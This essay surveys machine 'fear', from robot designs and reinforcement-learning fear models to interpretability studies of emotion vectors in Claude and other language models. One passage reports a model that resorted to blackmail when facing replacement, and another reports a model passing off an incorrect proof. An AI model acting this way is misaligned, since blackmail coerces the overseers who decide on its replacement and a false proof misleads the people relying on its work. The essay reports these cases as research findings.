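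| Test | Alarm robot | Tagging robot | Sentence robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the forklift | Equally wary everywhere | Wary wherever the forklift is | Plans around the new position |
| Bring in a lookalike, in full view | No change | Wary only of the original | Depends on what "the forklift" refers to |
| Report that the engine is gone | Still wary of everything | Still gets ready to retreat | Stops avoiding the forklift |
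| Negate or recombine | Nothing to negate | Can only vary the object and the value | Can do both |

Only the tagging robot counts as fearing an object, as far as design can settle the matter. The forklift caused the alarm robot's state, but that state isn't about the forklift, just as the uneasy postman's mood isn't about what he ate for breakfast. The sentence robot represents the right danger but only predicts it. If the sentence also set off the changes in attention and readiness, the robot could reasonably be said to fear that the forklift will hit it. A propositionalist would presumably prefer that design.

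The engineer could also install both the tag and the sentence. News about the engine would then remove the sentence but leave the tag. Of these designs, this may be the closest to a frightened person, who usually has thoughts about what she fears as well as a reaction to it.

Someone who thinks that fear requires conscious feeling, or a stake in one's own survival, may deny that any of these robots is afraid. Hamilton (2014), in *On the Possibility of Robots Having Emotions*, sets a lower standard, under which a machine has emotions if it assigns value to things around it according to its needs and goals, and uses that value to decide what to do. Hamilton says that Kismet and Leonardo, two expressive robots built at MIT, have emotions but not feelings. The tagging robot would also qualify if staying undamaged counts as one of its goals. But a machine could assign a value to a stimulus, act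 on that value and keep no record of which thing it had valued, so meeting Hamilton's standard doesn't guarantee an emotion with a lasting target.

### Fear of the whole scene

Many of the systems that engineers describe as fearful are closer to the alarm robot. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes an early one, designed to stop game-playing programs from repeating fatal mistakes. Once a program learns to avoid a disaster, its store of recent experience fills with safe play, and the program forgets what it had learned about the disaster.

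Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates how likely a situation is to lead to catastrophe within a set number of moves. It learns from equal numbers of safe situations and situations that came shortly before a catastrophe, and it keeps the dangerous ones permanently. The program uses Q-learning, like the robot that learned to leave the gate shut, but it adjusts each estimate towards a lower target:

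R + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The fear model adds the last term. F(s′) is the model's estimate of the probability of catastrophe in the new situation, and λ, the fear factor, sets how heavily that estimate counts. With a fear factor of 0.5, the penalty for a situation that the model rates at 0.8 is 0.4.

Lipton and colleagues tested this on a simple game in which a player earns more by standing higher on a hill but dies by going over the edge. The ordinary program kept dying from time to time, however long it trained. Every program with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. The fear model also raised scores in three Atari games, though in *Seaquest* the program died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues also proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best strategy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in dangerous situations, an accurate fear model lowers the average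 reward by at most λε, where λ is the fear factor. With a fear factor of 0.5 and 2% of the time in danger, the loss is at most 0.01.

When the program had to balance a pole on a moving cart, some runs went badly because the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, too late to recover. On better runs it often gave milder warnings, between 0.1 and 0.5. These results support having the yard robot start preparing while the forklift is still some way off.

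The fear model's output has no object. In *Freeway*, a chicken crosses a road full of traffic, and the model returns one probability for the whole situation. If two cars are approaching, that probability isn't tied to either one. The network might track individual cars internally, but the experiments didn't test for this. The fear model also affects only what the program learns. The program chooses its moves from the Q estimates alone, so an engineer could remove the fear model after training without changing how the chicken crosses the road. The program has therefore acquired something more like a cautious habit than an episode of fear.

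Sanchez and colleagues tried to teach an agent to avoid a fatal situation before it had ever been in one. Their agent moves around a simulated environment, Sidewalk, where some steps represent death by ending the run, with no penalty to learn from. To warn the agent, as a parent warns a child about a hot stove, they gave it 38 short sequences of images that approach the fatal step and 38 that don't. A memory network compares the agent's recent views with these sequences and subtracts reward when the resemblance to danger passes a threshold.

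| What the agent learned from | Average length of a run, out of 150 steps |
|---|---|
| No fear | 115 |
| Fear of single images | 61 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 |

The agent that feared single images did worst because it received at least a small penalty at every step, which made ending the run its best option. At the two lower thresholds, agents that feared sequences survived longer than the agent with no fear but hardly ever reached the goal. Their average task reward was about 0.001 or less, compared with 0.77 for a method that started from a ready-made good strategy.

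A sequence of views contains more information than a single alarm number, because it shows the agent getting closer to the hazard. If this agent's fear has an object, though, that object is a kind of approach to a hazard. The agent keeps no record of any particular thing, and any scene that looked similar enough would set off the same penalty.

The driving system of Rong and colleagues is a mixed case. Several networks predict how the traffic will develop over the next few steps. The system combines the average risk of collision with the average uncertainty of the predictions into a single fear signal. High fear adds to a running total named after norepinephrine, and low fear adds to another named after serotonin. The balance between the two determines whether the car uses its ordinary driving policy or an emergency one. Rong and colleagues report that the system completed more journeys than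 earlier methods and recovered from collisions faster.

The overall signal has no object, and part of it measures uncertainty, which isn't always danger. But the emergency policy uses the list of risky neighbours, each with its own braking demand, so it picks out particular vehicles. That is closer to the tagging robot than anything in the other two systems. Unlike the tagging robot, though, this system draws up its list from current distances and speeds. A van that has cut in three times gets the same braking demand as any other vehicle at the same distance and speed, because the system stores no value for the van. To give this car a lasting fear of the van, an engineer would have to store what happened in a record that stayed linked to the van as it moved through traffic.

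### Fear of a place, and fear worked out in words

Some robots keep a lasting record of what went wrong, but attach it to a location rather than an object. The robot in *E2Map* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) has a map divided into small squares. When it collides with something, one AI model looks at images from before, during and after the event and describes what happened. A language model then scores the robot's "emotional response" to that description. The score raises the penalty for passing through the squares around the collision, so a single collision is enough to change the robot's route.

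Storing danger by location works well for a door, which stays where it is. A robot that stored the forklift's danger this way would fear a place, if its fear had an object at all. It would fail the first of the four tests, because once the forklift had moved from the north gate to the loading bay, the robot would keep avoiding the empty gate and have no reason to avoid the loading bay.

*Language as Cost* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to work without needing a collision. A model that handles both images and text lists what might go wrong in the scene, such as "A closed door may open abruptly." Another model gives each hazardous object an "anxiety score" from 1 to 3. The robot finds those objects in its camera image and raises the path-planning cost of the ground around them, over a wider area for higher scores.

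One experiment compared three methods in a simulated room, with ten runs for each hazard. A robot that mapped only solid obstacles avoided a newly placed danger sign every time, but failed every run with a door that suddenly opened or a chair whose occupant might stand up. E2Map succeeded in nine of the ten runs for each hazard, because it had to have an accident first. The robot with anxiety scores succeeded in all thirty runs.

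Here the score does belong to an object, and it can stay with that object if the robot finds the object again in a later image. But the robot gets the score by reasoning in sentences about what might happen, so this design most resembles the sentence robot. If the model learned that the door was bricked up, we would expect the score to disappear, though Oh and colleagues didn't test this. The reasoning is also slow. Each round takes about four seconds, and a forklift moving at 3 metres per second covers 12 metres in that time. A robot that relied on this reasoning would still need some faster reaction to a forklift coming round a corner.

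### Tags on memories

*Emotions in Artificial Intelligence* (Borotschnig, 2025) proposes attaching emotions to remembered events. It is a thought experiment with an outline of a program, not a working system. The machine stores each episode with a tag, such as a list of numbers for the strength of each basic emotion. In a new situation, it first works out emotions from its current needs, such as a low battery. It then looks for similar episodes in memory and combines their tags with these emotions. The combined emotions quickly suggest actions, which the machine can revise through slower deliberation. Borotschnig thinks this would save a machine from simulating every option, but warns that it could mislead the machine in fast-changing or hostile surroundings.

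Whether such a fear has an object depends on how the machine measures similarity. Suppose the yard robot stores each of its three near-collisions with the same three features (the forklift, the north gate and dusk) and a fear of 0.9, and its fear in a new situation is 0.9 times the share of those features that match. At the north gate at dusk without the forklift, two of the three features match, so its fear is 0.6. If it meets the same forklift in a shed at noon, only one feature matches and its fear is 0.3, half of what it was at the gate.

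The engineer could correct this by giving the forklift's identity much more weight than the other features, or by searching memory separately for each object in view. The tags would then work much like the tagging robot's values, but this robot could also recall what the forklift had done. Borotschnig leaves such choices open and asks only that the machine compare situations at several levels of detail.

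The earlier systems that Borotschnig surveys also do little to give emotions a target. Some agents choose tasks according to their satisfaction and boredom, and others have emotions that depend on how well their predictions are improving. These signals concern the agent's own progress. They may be useful imitations of boredom or frustration, but an engineer who wanted a robot to fear a forklift would have to add the forklift as the target of the fear.

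### How these designs fail

In a simple test, an alarm without an object looks the same as fear of an object. If the forklift is the only thing in the yard, the alarm robot backs away from it just as the tagging robot does. To tell them apart, the engineer needs to put something harmless beside the forklift, as in the test with the dog and the swan. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) describes a comparable problem in a model that assesses hazards in images. Adding a fear-related pattern to the model's internal activity shifted its criterion, which is roughly how much evidence it needs before it calls something hazardous. The criterion applies to everything the model assesses, so the shift isn't evidence that the model fears anything in particular.

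A danger value can also spread from one object to others. Suppose the forklift is yellow and the robot's memory links the value to that colour as well as to the forklift's record. The robot will become wary of people in yellow safety jackets, the people it most needs to work beside. Howard gives the similar example of a machine that has learned to connect red with fire and so treats a red car as a danger. A stricter threshold for resemblance only partly helps. At a threshold of 0.95, the agents of Sanchez and colleagues found the goal more often than at lower thresholds, but their runs were shorter than those of the agent with no fear.

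Spreading is hard to reverse because avoidance keeps the robot from discovering its mistake. Howard built a simulated agent that searches a grid for food, some of it poisonous, and remembers where it had bad experiences. In one run it took 12 moves to reach food that was 10 moves away, because the shorter route had more bad memories on it. Bad memories made up 40.5% of the total penalty it assigned to the longer route. The agent could see the whole grid, so ignorance of the layout doesn't explain the detour. The yard robot could get stuck in the same way, because its danger value falls only when it passes the forklift safely, and a high value makes it less likely to pass. The engineer might have to drive the robot past the parked forklift herself. Howard likewise recommends "therapeutic" interventions to retest what an agent has learned to avoid.

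Limiting the planner also has a drawback. Howard treats a lasting disagreement between a robot's immediate reactions and its overall plan as a fault, which he calls belief incoherence, and suggests weighing the two and then committing to one. An engineer who fully adopted that remedy would get a more efficient robot, but its state would no longer persist whatever the robot believed, which is what made it resemble the visitor's fear. She could compromise by letting the planner control the wheels completely while the camera and motors go on reacting.

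Sometimes the word "fear" adds nothing to a description of how a machine behaves. *Go Big or Go Home* (2026) simulates small two-wheeled robots that respond to a light standing in for a predator. When a robot detects the light on one side, its controller slows the opposite wheel, and the robot turns away. The paper notes that this behaviour can be interpreted as "fear", following a tradition of simple vehicles that goes back to the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. But the robots avoid obstacles in nearly the same way, and nobody would call that even mild fear. For an obstacle, the controller slows the opposite wheel slightly less, so the robot turns more gently.

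An engineer can test whether "fear" is a good label for a robot's state by removing the word and checking what she still needs to explain the robot's behavior. Suppose she renamed the tagging robot's danger value "variable 12". The robot would still watch one of two identical forklifts and get ready to back away from it, even after its planner had learned that the engine was gone. To explain this, she would still need to mention that forklift and its near-collisions. With the light-avoiding robots, she could replace "fear" with "turns away from light" and predict everything they do.

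## Testing a language model for emotions that have objects

The engineer could test her robot's danger value because she had written it and knew where it was stored. Nobody writes a variable for fear into a language model, so if training has produced something similar, researchers have to find it in the model's internal activity before they can ask what it is about.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic made the most extensive attempt in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They looked for representations of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, studied what activates them, and altered them to see how the model's behaviour would change. They learned a good deal about whose emotion a representation concerns, but much less about what the emotion is directed at.

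### How to find an emotion vector

As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token and updates the list in a series of steps called layers. An emotion vector is a direction in these activations, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases that goes with an emotion concept such as "afraid".

To find these patterns, Sofroniew and colleagues chose 171 emotion words and had Claude write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. For each emotion, they asked for 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, for a total of 205,200 stories. They banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so a story had to convey fear in other ways, such as shaking hands or shallow breathing. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which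 point the emotion should be clear.

The "afraid" vector is the average activation for the afraid stories minus the average across all the emotions. If each token's activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 4) for the afraid stories and (2, 3) for all the emotions together, the vector would be (3, 1). Some of that difference might have nothing to do with emotion, so the researchers also recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues. They found the main directions that together accounted for half the variation in those activations, and removed them from every vector. If the neutral activations varied only in the second number, the corrected vector would be (3, 0). A passage activates the vector to the extent that the model's activations on that passage point in the vector's direction.

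This procedure also removes most of what the characters were afraid of. In one story, a scientist dreads a call with a rival who may accuse the scientist of stealing his work. In another, a man who complains about his partner to his mother in Russian drops his coffee cup when the partner reveals that he has been learning the language. Averaging over 1,200 such stories keeps what they have in common, fear in general. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) explicitly aims for this, and extracts "context-agnostic" directions for six emotions. A vector of this kind might give an emotion its type, and perhaps its formal object, but it can't contain the emotion's target. If a model fears something in particular, the target must come from whatever the model combines with the vector.

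The vectors pass some basic checks. The "afraid" vector raises the probability of tokens such as "panic" and "terror". It also became active when a user wrote that someone was trying to break into their apartment and that their phone was almost dead, although the message didn't mention fear.

### Dangerous doses and denied feelings

A vector taken from stories about frightened people might respond only to signs that somebody is frightened. One experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues makes this less likely. In the prompt, a user says they feel great, reports that they have just taken some Tylenol and their pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose, from a safe 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg. Early layers showed no clear difference between the two prompts. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, and the gap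 was widest at the last token before the model's reply. Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a similar test in which activity along the "afraid" vector rose steadily with the stated dose while "calm" fell.

The speaker in this prompt is cheerful, so the vector can't simply reflect the speaker's mood. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that it reflects the model's assessment of the situation. That seems right, but this assessment could still be a forecast of an alarmed reply, since a model trained to predict text has to anticipate how people respond to an overdose. The peak just before the reply fits both interpretations.

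It also matters whether the vector represents danger or fear. Grzankowski's empirical test is to look for a component that represents danger and that different processes can use. An emotion vector is reusable, but it comes from stories about people who are afraid, and people can be in danger without being afraid. The Tylenol prompt separates danger from the user's feelings but not from the assistant's expected reaction. To separate danger from both, an experimenter would need a scene in which the danger is great but nobody, including whoever speaks next, will be alarmed. A story in which a bomb disposal expert chats to a bored colleague while cutting a wire might work.

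Another experiment compared users who reported feeling an emotion with users who reported not feeling it. At the emotion word, early layers responded similarly to both. By the late layers, activity for the emotion had dropped to nearly zero when the user denied feeling it, but stayed high when the user affirmed it. The late layers therefore register more than the presence of a word like "afraid". This doesn't show that the model's emotions have propositional content, though, because the users negated the feeling, not what it was about.

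### Whose emotion it is

A conversation usually involves at least two parties, and the model has to distinguish their emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's feelings should differ from those in a sensible reply, such as one from a user who is sure that weeks of sharp chest pains are nothing to worry about. Activity at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with activity just before the reply (0.11). Activity just before the reply correlated more strongly with the reply's emotional content (0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

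The researchers also tested whether the model can connect an emotion with the right person. They wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions, each followed by a statement that refers to both people again. When the statement referred to a calm friend as "her", the "calm" vector had low activation in early layers and became active in later ones, while activation of the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The word "her" carries no emotion, so the model must have retrieved the friend's emotion from earlier in the text.

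To test whether Claude has special representations for its own character, the team generated dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant had randomly chosen emotions. They extracted separate vectors for each party's emotion during each party's turns. The vector for the assistant's fear while the assistant speaks was very similar to the vector for the human's fear while the human speaks. Both were nearly orthogonal to (pointed in directions almost unrelated to) the vectors for the listener's fear. So the model distinguishes the current speaker's emotions from the listener's, but neither kind of vector is specific to the assistant or the user. Dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave the same pattern.

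The vectors for the other speaker seem to include a reaction to that speaker. When the researchers added the vector for the other speaker's fear to a simple greeting, Claude told the user that they were safe. The vector for the present speaker's fear made Claude write as if it were frightened and needed help. The present-speaker emotion most similar to the other speaker's fear was "valiant", followed by "paranoid" and "vigilant".

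People's emotions often last longer than the sentence that mentions them, so the team also looked for a state that would stay active throughout a character's turns. They generated dialogues and stories in which a character hid an emotion, discussed an unrelated, neutral topic or wrote fiction about people who felt differently. They then trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions the character really felt from the model's activations. On new examples of the same kinds, it was right 76% of the time when the character hid the emotion and 39% of the time when the topic was neutral, compared with about 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents it was only weakly active, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect it had learned quirks of the training examples.

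In a related search for hidden emotions, researchers found vectors for denying emotions. When they added the vector for denying fear to the model's activations, a character whose creditor had threatened to kill him insisted that he wasn't afraid of anything. The researchers call this "emotion deflection" and don't treat it as a hidden fear, partly because adding deflection vectors had little effect on the model's behaviour in a test of misconduct.

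The failure to find a lasting state may matter less than it seems, because the model doesn't need to keep a person's emotion active if it can look it up whenever the text returns to her. The tagging robot similarly kept the forklift's danger value in its record while the forklift was out of sight. However, the robot's record was for the dangerous object. In the experiments with two people, the model retrieved the emotion of the person it was reading about, which is information about who has the emotion rather than what it is about.

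### What happens when researchers change the vectors

Researchers can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. To check whether a vector affects behaviour, they add it to the activations or subtract it while the model runs, which they call steering.

Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to study what Claude prefers. They listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and had the model choose between every pair. They used these choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Before any steering, activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and activities that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

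They then steered half of the activities and left the other half alone. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, steering one with "blissful" would make the model choose it about 77% of the time, and steering it with "hostile" would reduce that to about 15%. Across 35 emotion vectors, those associated with high scores before steering also tended to raise scores when added, with a correlation of 0.85.

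This experiment comes closest to giving an emotion an object. The researchers added an emotion vector only while the model was reading the words for one activity, and the model's preference for that activity changed relative to the alternative in the same prompt. At a moderate strength, the "blissful" vector led the model to describe defrauding elderly people as delightful. So the model can treat an emotion as attached to one item among several. But the researchers created that attachment by choosing which words to steer. When they measured the model's activations without steering, each prompt contained only one activity, so those measurements don't show whether the model keeps its own evaluations of two things separate when it considers both. The effect of steering also seems to depend mostly on how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and something can be unpleasant without being frightening.

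In a better-known experiment, the model plays an email assistant that learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical size of the activations raised this to 72%, while adding "calm" at the same strength reduced it to zero.

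Here the researchers steered the model throughout the whole scenario, as if they had put it in a mood. Under stronger "angry" steering, the model told the entire company about the executive's affair and turned on two colleagues, one who had kept the affair secret and another who had only expressed concern. The same vector was active throughout, so it can't explain why the anger fell on these three people in these three ways. The model must have found its targets in the emails. This is good evidence that a model can *write* anger with a target, but it doesn't establish whether an internal state links the anger to each person or whether an angry tone and a list of names are enough.

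### Fear or a kind of situation

Some researchers doubt that these vectors represent emotions. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the testing report Anthropic published with the model in April 2026. The system card uses emotion vectors to study misbehaviour. Peiris proposes that the model may instead be tracking features of its situation, such as how few options it has left or whether its actions can be undone. Because people describe situations in emotional language, the emotion vectors would partly reflect these features.

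In one episode Peiris discusses, a model attempts a proof that can't be done. The "desperate" vector became more active while the model was stuck and less active when it settled on a trivial trick. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds this odd if the vectors track emotions, because the model had achieved nothing. But people are often satisfied with bad proofs, since an emotion depends on how things seem to the person who has it. Better evidence against the vectors tracking emotions is that a vector for paranoia and one for perfectionism, which is a personality trait rather than an emotion, both made the model more likely to stop and think before destructive actions. Peiris suggests that both may have put the model in a cautious, risk-aware context.

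The contrast between emotions and situations is less sharp for fear than it looks, because Lazarus's core relational theme for fear is itself a kind of situation. A state that tracked this theme would have much of the content that fear is supposed to have. But if the "afraid" vector tracked only a shortage of options, it would not represent danger, even if the two usually occur together. An experimenter could separate them by comparing a harmless, unsolvable puzzle with a fire in a building that has many exits.

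A dangerous situation also has two parts, someone in danger and something that endangers them. A model that represented only "an agent under threat" would be missing the second part, which would have to be the target of any fear.

### Results from other models

The strongest check on Anthropic's study so far tested how the emotion vectors relate to one another. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors differed mainly, roughly speaking, in how pleasant the emotion was, and next in how intense it was. Psychologists call these valence and arousal. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that had only been pre-trained, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. Agreement with human ratings of valence was 0.72, compared with 0.81 in the original study. For arousal it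 was 0.67, compared with 0.66, but the arousal dimension appeared only with the full list of 171 emotions and only in later layers, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

Much of this structure was already present in the numbers Gemma assigns to words before it processes any context. At that stage, valence correlated with the human ratings at 0.48. A tidy map of emotions may therefore come in large part from the meanings of emotion words, and we can learn little from it about whether a model is responding to a threat.

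Hollowell did not replicate the results on dosage, negation and second mentions of a person, which matter most for content. In a related test with 12 prompts like the one about the break-in, the simplest scoring method never picked out the intended emotion. Another method put the intended emotion among the top 15 for all 12 prompts, but Hollowell chose it after the first had failed and treats the result only as a clue. The test was also at a disadvantage because it measured activity at the end of the user's message, which had been the weaker place to measure in Claude too.

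Two studies that Hollowell cites disagree about how much the vectors depend on the texts researchers use to find them. Maheswaran and Desarkar found that vectors from different datasets were nearly interchangeable. But van der Ben and colleagues found that the vectors' agreement with human ratings of arousal was at most 0.21 with one set of stories and between 0.41 and 0.45 with another.

Other studies test whether models use this information. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, took vectors for eight emotions from two small Qwen models and removed them while the models judged whether tweets were positive or negative. Removing any part of a model's activity can do damage, so they compared this with removing random directions that changed the activity by about the same amount. Removing the emotion vectors lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points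 more than the random removal in the smaller model and by 1.10 points more in the larger one. On film reviews, the extra losses were about 0.6 points and were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Khan and colleagues don't claim to have found a specifically emotional mechanism.

A model can also represent a user's emotion without taking it on. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a simple classifier could identify the emotion in a user's message from the activations of a small Llama model 63.6% of the time. While writing its reply, the model gave emotional words 1.89 times as much attention as the user's other words. Yet in 77% of examples, the user's emotion was less evident in the reply than in the message. A test that finds fear in a model's activations therefore needs to establish whether the fear comes from the text the model is reading or is part of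 the response it is preparing.

Researchers have also found emotion vectors using pictures of facial expressions. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that these vectors made three models more likely to name the matching emotion and, on average, less likely to name others. A photograph of a frightened face usually doesn't show what frightened the person, so these vectors are no more likely to have targets than vectors taken from stories.

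*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to the question of targets. It searched five models for the judgements people make when deciding whether someone is to blame, such as whether he acted intentionally and whether he had an obligation to act otherwise. In some of the models, classifiers could read intention and obligation from the activations with nearly 90% accuracy. Appraisal theories of emotion hold that such judgements help to produce anger. Because the judgements are about a particular agent, they could in principle give anger a target, but the study doesn't connect them to emotion vectors.

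*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) comes closest to fear. It describes a system that stores the emotion vector from an earlier episode and adds it back when the model meets a similar situation. After a threatening episode in a warehouse, the model wrote more menacing continuations about a quiet residential street after sunset, but not about a sunny marketplace. The paper compares this with fear conditioning. The fear spreads according to how similar two scenes are, much as it would in Borotschnig's proposed machine with its tagged memories. An experimenter could test whether the fear had a more specific target by moving whoever was threatening in the warehouse to the marketplace and checking whether the model's continuations about the marketplace became more menacing.

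### Why an owner is not a target

In the experiments with two people, the model links an emotion to the person who has it. This doesn't show that the model represents the emotion's object. If Marta is afraid of a dog, the dog is the object of her fear. A model could keep perfect track of who is afraid without representing what anyone is afraid of.

The words on which a vector is most active don't reveal the emotion's target either. Sofroniew and colleagues describe a user who sends a confusing message full of misused technical terms. The "afraid" vector became active as Claude considered whether the user might be unwell, and the researchers present this as fear towards the user. Yet they also interpret it as concern for the user's wellbeing, which would make it fear *for* the user, not *of* the user. The vector is the same in both cases, so its activity doesn't distinguish them. Hollowell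 also found that at least 52% of the vectors in Gemma were most active on tokens such as punctuation that carry no concept of their own, and these are not plausible targets of an emotion.

To show that a fear has a target, an experimenter has to keep the frightened person the same and change what she fears. No experiment described so far does this.

### A test with two threats

The following proposed test, whose numbers are invented, adapts the one for a robot that shares a yard with a dog and a swan. The model reads two versions of a story in which Marta has to walk past both animals. In one, the dog snarls and strains at a frayed rope while the swan sleeps. In the other, the swan hisses and charges while the dog sleeps. Both versions then continue with the same neutral sentences, in which Marta checks the time, notices the dog and notices the swan. The experimenter measures how active the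 "afraid" vector is in late layers when the text mentions each animal again.

For each version, the experimenter subtracts the activity at the sleeping animal from the activity at the threatening one, and averages the two differences. The table shows what three models might do.

| What the model does | Dog threatens: at "dog" | Dog threatens: at "swan" | Swan threatens: at "dog" | Swan threatens: at "swan" | Score |
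|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds dogs scarier than swans | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Is alarmed by the whole scene | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Links the alarm to the threat | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The swap cancels out any general association between dogs and fear. Without it, a model that merely had this association would appear to pass, because its activity would be higher at "dog" than at "swan". Half of the stories should bring the swan back before the dog, in case activity from one animal carries over to the next.

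A positive score could still mislead in two ways. First, a second mention of someone tends to bring back that person's own emotion, so activity at "dog" might represent the dog's fear if the model takes a snarling dog to be a frightened one. The experimenter can rule this out by using things that have no emotions, such as a ladder and an electric cable, and changing which of them is damaged. Second, the score doesn't distinguish between what is dangerous and what Marta fears. To separate the two, some stories should have Marta relaxed about the snarling dog and terrified of the sleeping swan. The vector follows the danger if it is then more active at the dog, and Marta's fear if it is more active at the swan.

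A stricter version of the test uses a story about two people. Marta fears the dog and likes the swan, while Tom fears the swan and likes the dog. Each person then notices each animal in turn. Both people are afraid of something and both animals frighten someone, so a model that tracked only who is afraid or only what is frightening would respond equally to all four pairs. If activity were high for Marta with the dog and Tom with the swan, but low for the other two pairs, that would show that the model represents who fears what.

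We could also use the test to look for a fear whose object is a proposition. Suppose a burglar fears the guard dog and a shopkeeper fears that the dog is not in the yard. A later sentence reports either that the dog is in the yard or that the yard is empty. If the model has only linked each man's fear to the dog, mentioning the dog should raise the activity for both men, and mentioning the empty yard should raise it for neither. If the model represents the shopkeeper's fear as a fear that the dog is absent, the activity for him should rise when the yard is empty and fall when the dog is there.

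All these fears belong to characters in a story. To test the assistant's own state, an experimenter could give it a task that involves two scripts, one of which would delete the only copy of a user's files, and swap which script is dangerous. The experimenter would measure the vector for the present speaker at the points where the assistant mentions each script in its reasoning.

Measuring activity isn't enough to show that the model uses the link. As in the preference experiment, the researchers could add the "afraid" vector only to the words for one animal, then ask the model which way Marta should walk. They would need to compare the result with the effects of random vectors of the same size, as Khan and colleagues did, and of another unpleasant emotion, such as sadness. The comparison with sadness can be hard to set up. *FearCaut-Qwen* planned to separate fear from sadness by how arousing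 the two were, but among its 1,766 images the sad ones were slightly more arousing than the fearful ones, and it found no usable strength at which to steer with sadness.

If the vector were equally active for both animals, the model might still represent the target in some other way. As Hollowell points out, a single direction does not specify which character has an emotion or which character it is directed towards. That link might depend on a combination of directions, or on information the model stores at earlier words and looks up later. To check this, the experimenter could take the version with the sleeping dog and replace everything the model stored for the words about that dog with what it stored for the snarling dog. If the model then has Marta avoid the dog as well as the swan, the stored activity must contain whatever makes the dog something to avoid, even if no emotion vector reveals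 it.

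## Telling an emotion from a representation of one

A language model that passed every test with Marta, the dog and the swan would represent who fears what, but that wouldn't be enough to make it afraid, since a novelist can represent a character's terror while feeling calm. Representing danger isn't enough either, as Goldie's man at the zoo shows. Anyone who says that a machine is afraid therefore needs a further condition. Some theorists look for a change in how the whole system works, others look for influence over its goals, and many people would simply ask whether it feels anything.

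### What Goldenberg and Gross ask for

The psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross responded to Anthropic's study of Claude in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (June 2026). For a system to have an emotion, they require that it interpret situations in a way that depends on context and then reorganise its own processing. They don't require a face, a racing heart or conscious feeling. When a person becomes afraid, her attention narrows to the threat, she makes decisions about it faster, and her memory favours emotional material. Goldenberg and Gross treat these changes as parts of the fear, not its effects. They would accept similar changes in a system without a single body. In their view, a threatened group can have a collective fear, because its attention narrows to the threat and it decides faster.

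They find the evidence on Claude mixed, granting that it detects emotional significance flexibly but thinking its emotion vectors are too uniform. The same event can frighten one person and excite another, and brain-imaging studies have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each emotion. A fear vector that is the same every time therefore seems to them to be a learned meaning rather than an episode of fear.

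Some of this uniformity comes from the method, because each vector is an average over many stories and an average is a single pattern however much the stories differ. Finding out how uniform the model's states are would require measuring how widely individual cases scatter around that average. The comparison with brains is also uneven, since the imaging studies pool many people and the vectors come from one model. Theorists who believe in affect programs would expect some consistency in people too.

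A consistent signal can also depend on how a system interprets its situation. Claude's "terrified" vector, for instance, responded to the dose in the Tylenol prompt. A stricter test would keep the event the same and change what is at stake. A flood warning should activate the "afraid" vector much more when the assistant is running a riverside campsite than when it is waiting for high water to try out a flood barrier.

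### Whether anyone measured attention

Goldenberg and Gross also call the evidence on reorganised processing mixed, but their claims about Claude are all negative. They deny that its attention narrows, that any of its processing speeds up, or that it weights incoming information differently for any length of time. They cite no measurements for these claims and instead infer them from the architecture, because each forward pass, the computation that produces one token, has a fixed structure.

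That inference is weak, because a fixed structure doesn't determine where attention goes. In a language model, "attention" is a set of weights that control how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. The model calculates these weights afresh for every input, so a frightening passage could concentrate them on the threat without changing the network, just as a person's attention can shift to a snake without any rewiring of the brain.

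Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, measured such a shift in simulated driving agents that use a similar attention mechanism. At each moment, an agent spreads its attention over 280 inputs describing its own car, other road users, the road, the traffic lights and the route. One agent was trained with a penalty that grew as a collision came closer. In the 31 drives where the risk varied enough to test, its attention to other road users tended to rise with the risk, with an average correlation of 0.29. In the 16 drives with the strongest link, the share of attention on other road users rose from 3.9% at low risk to 6.8% at high risk, but the typical increase is smaller.

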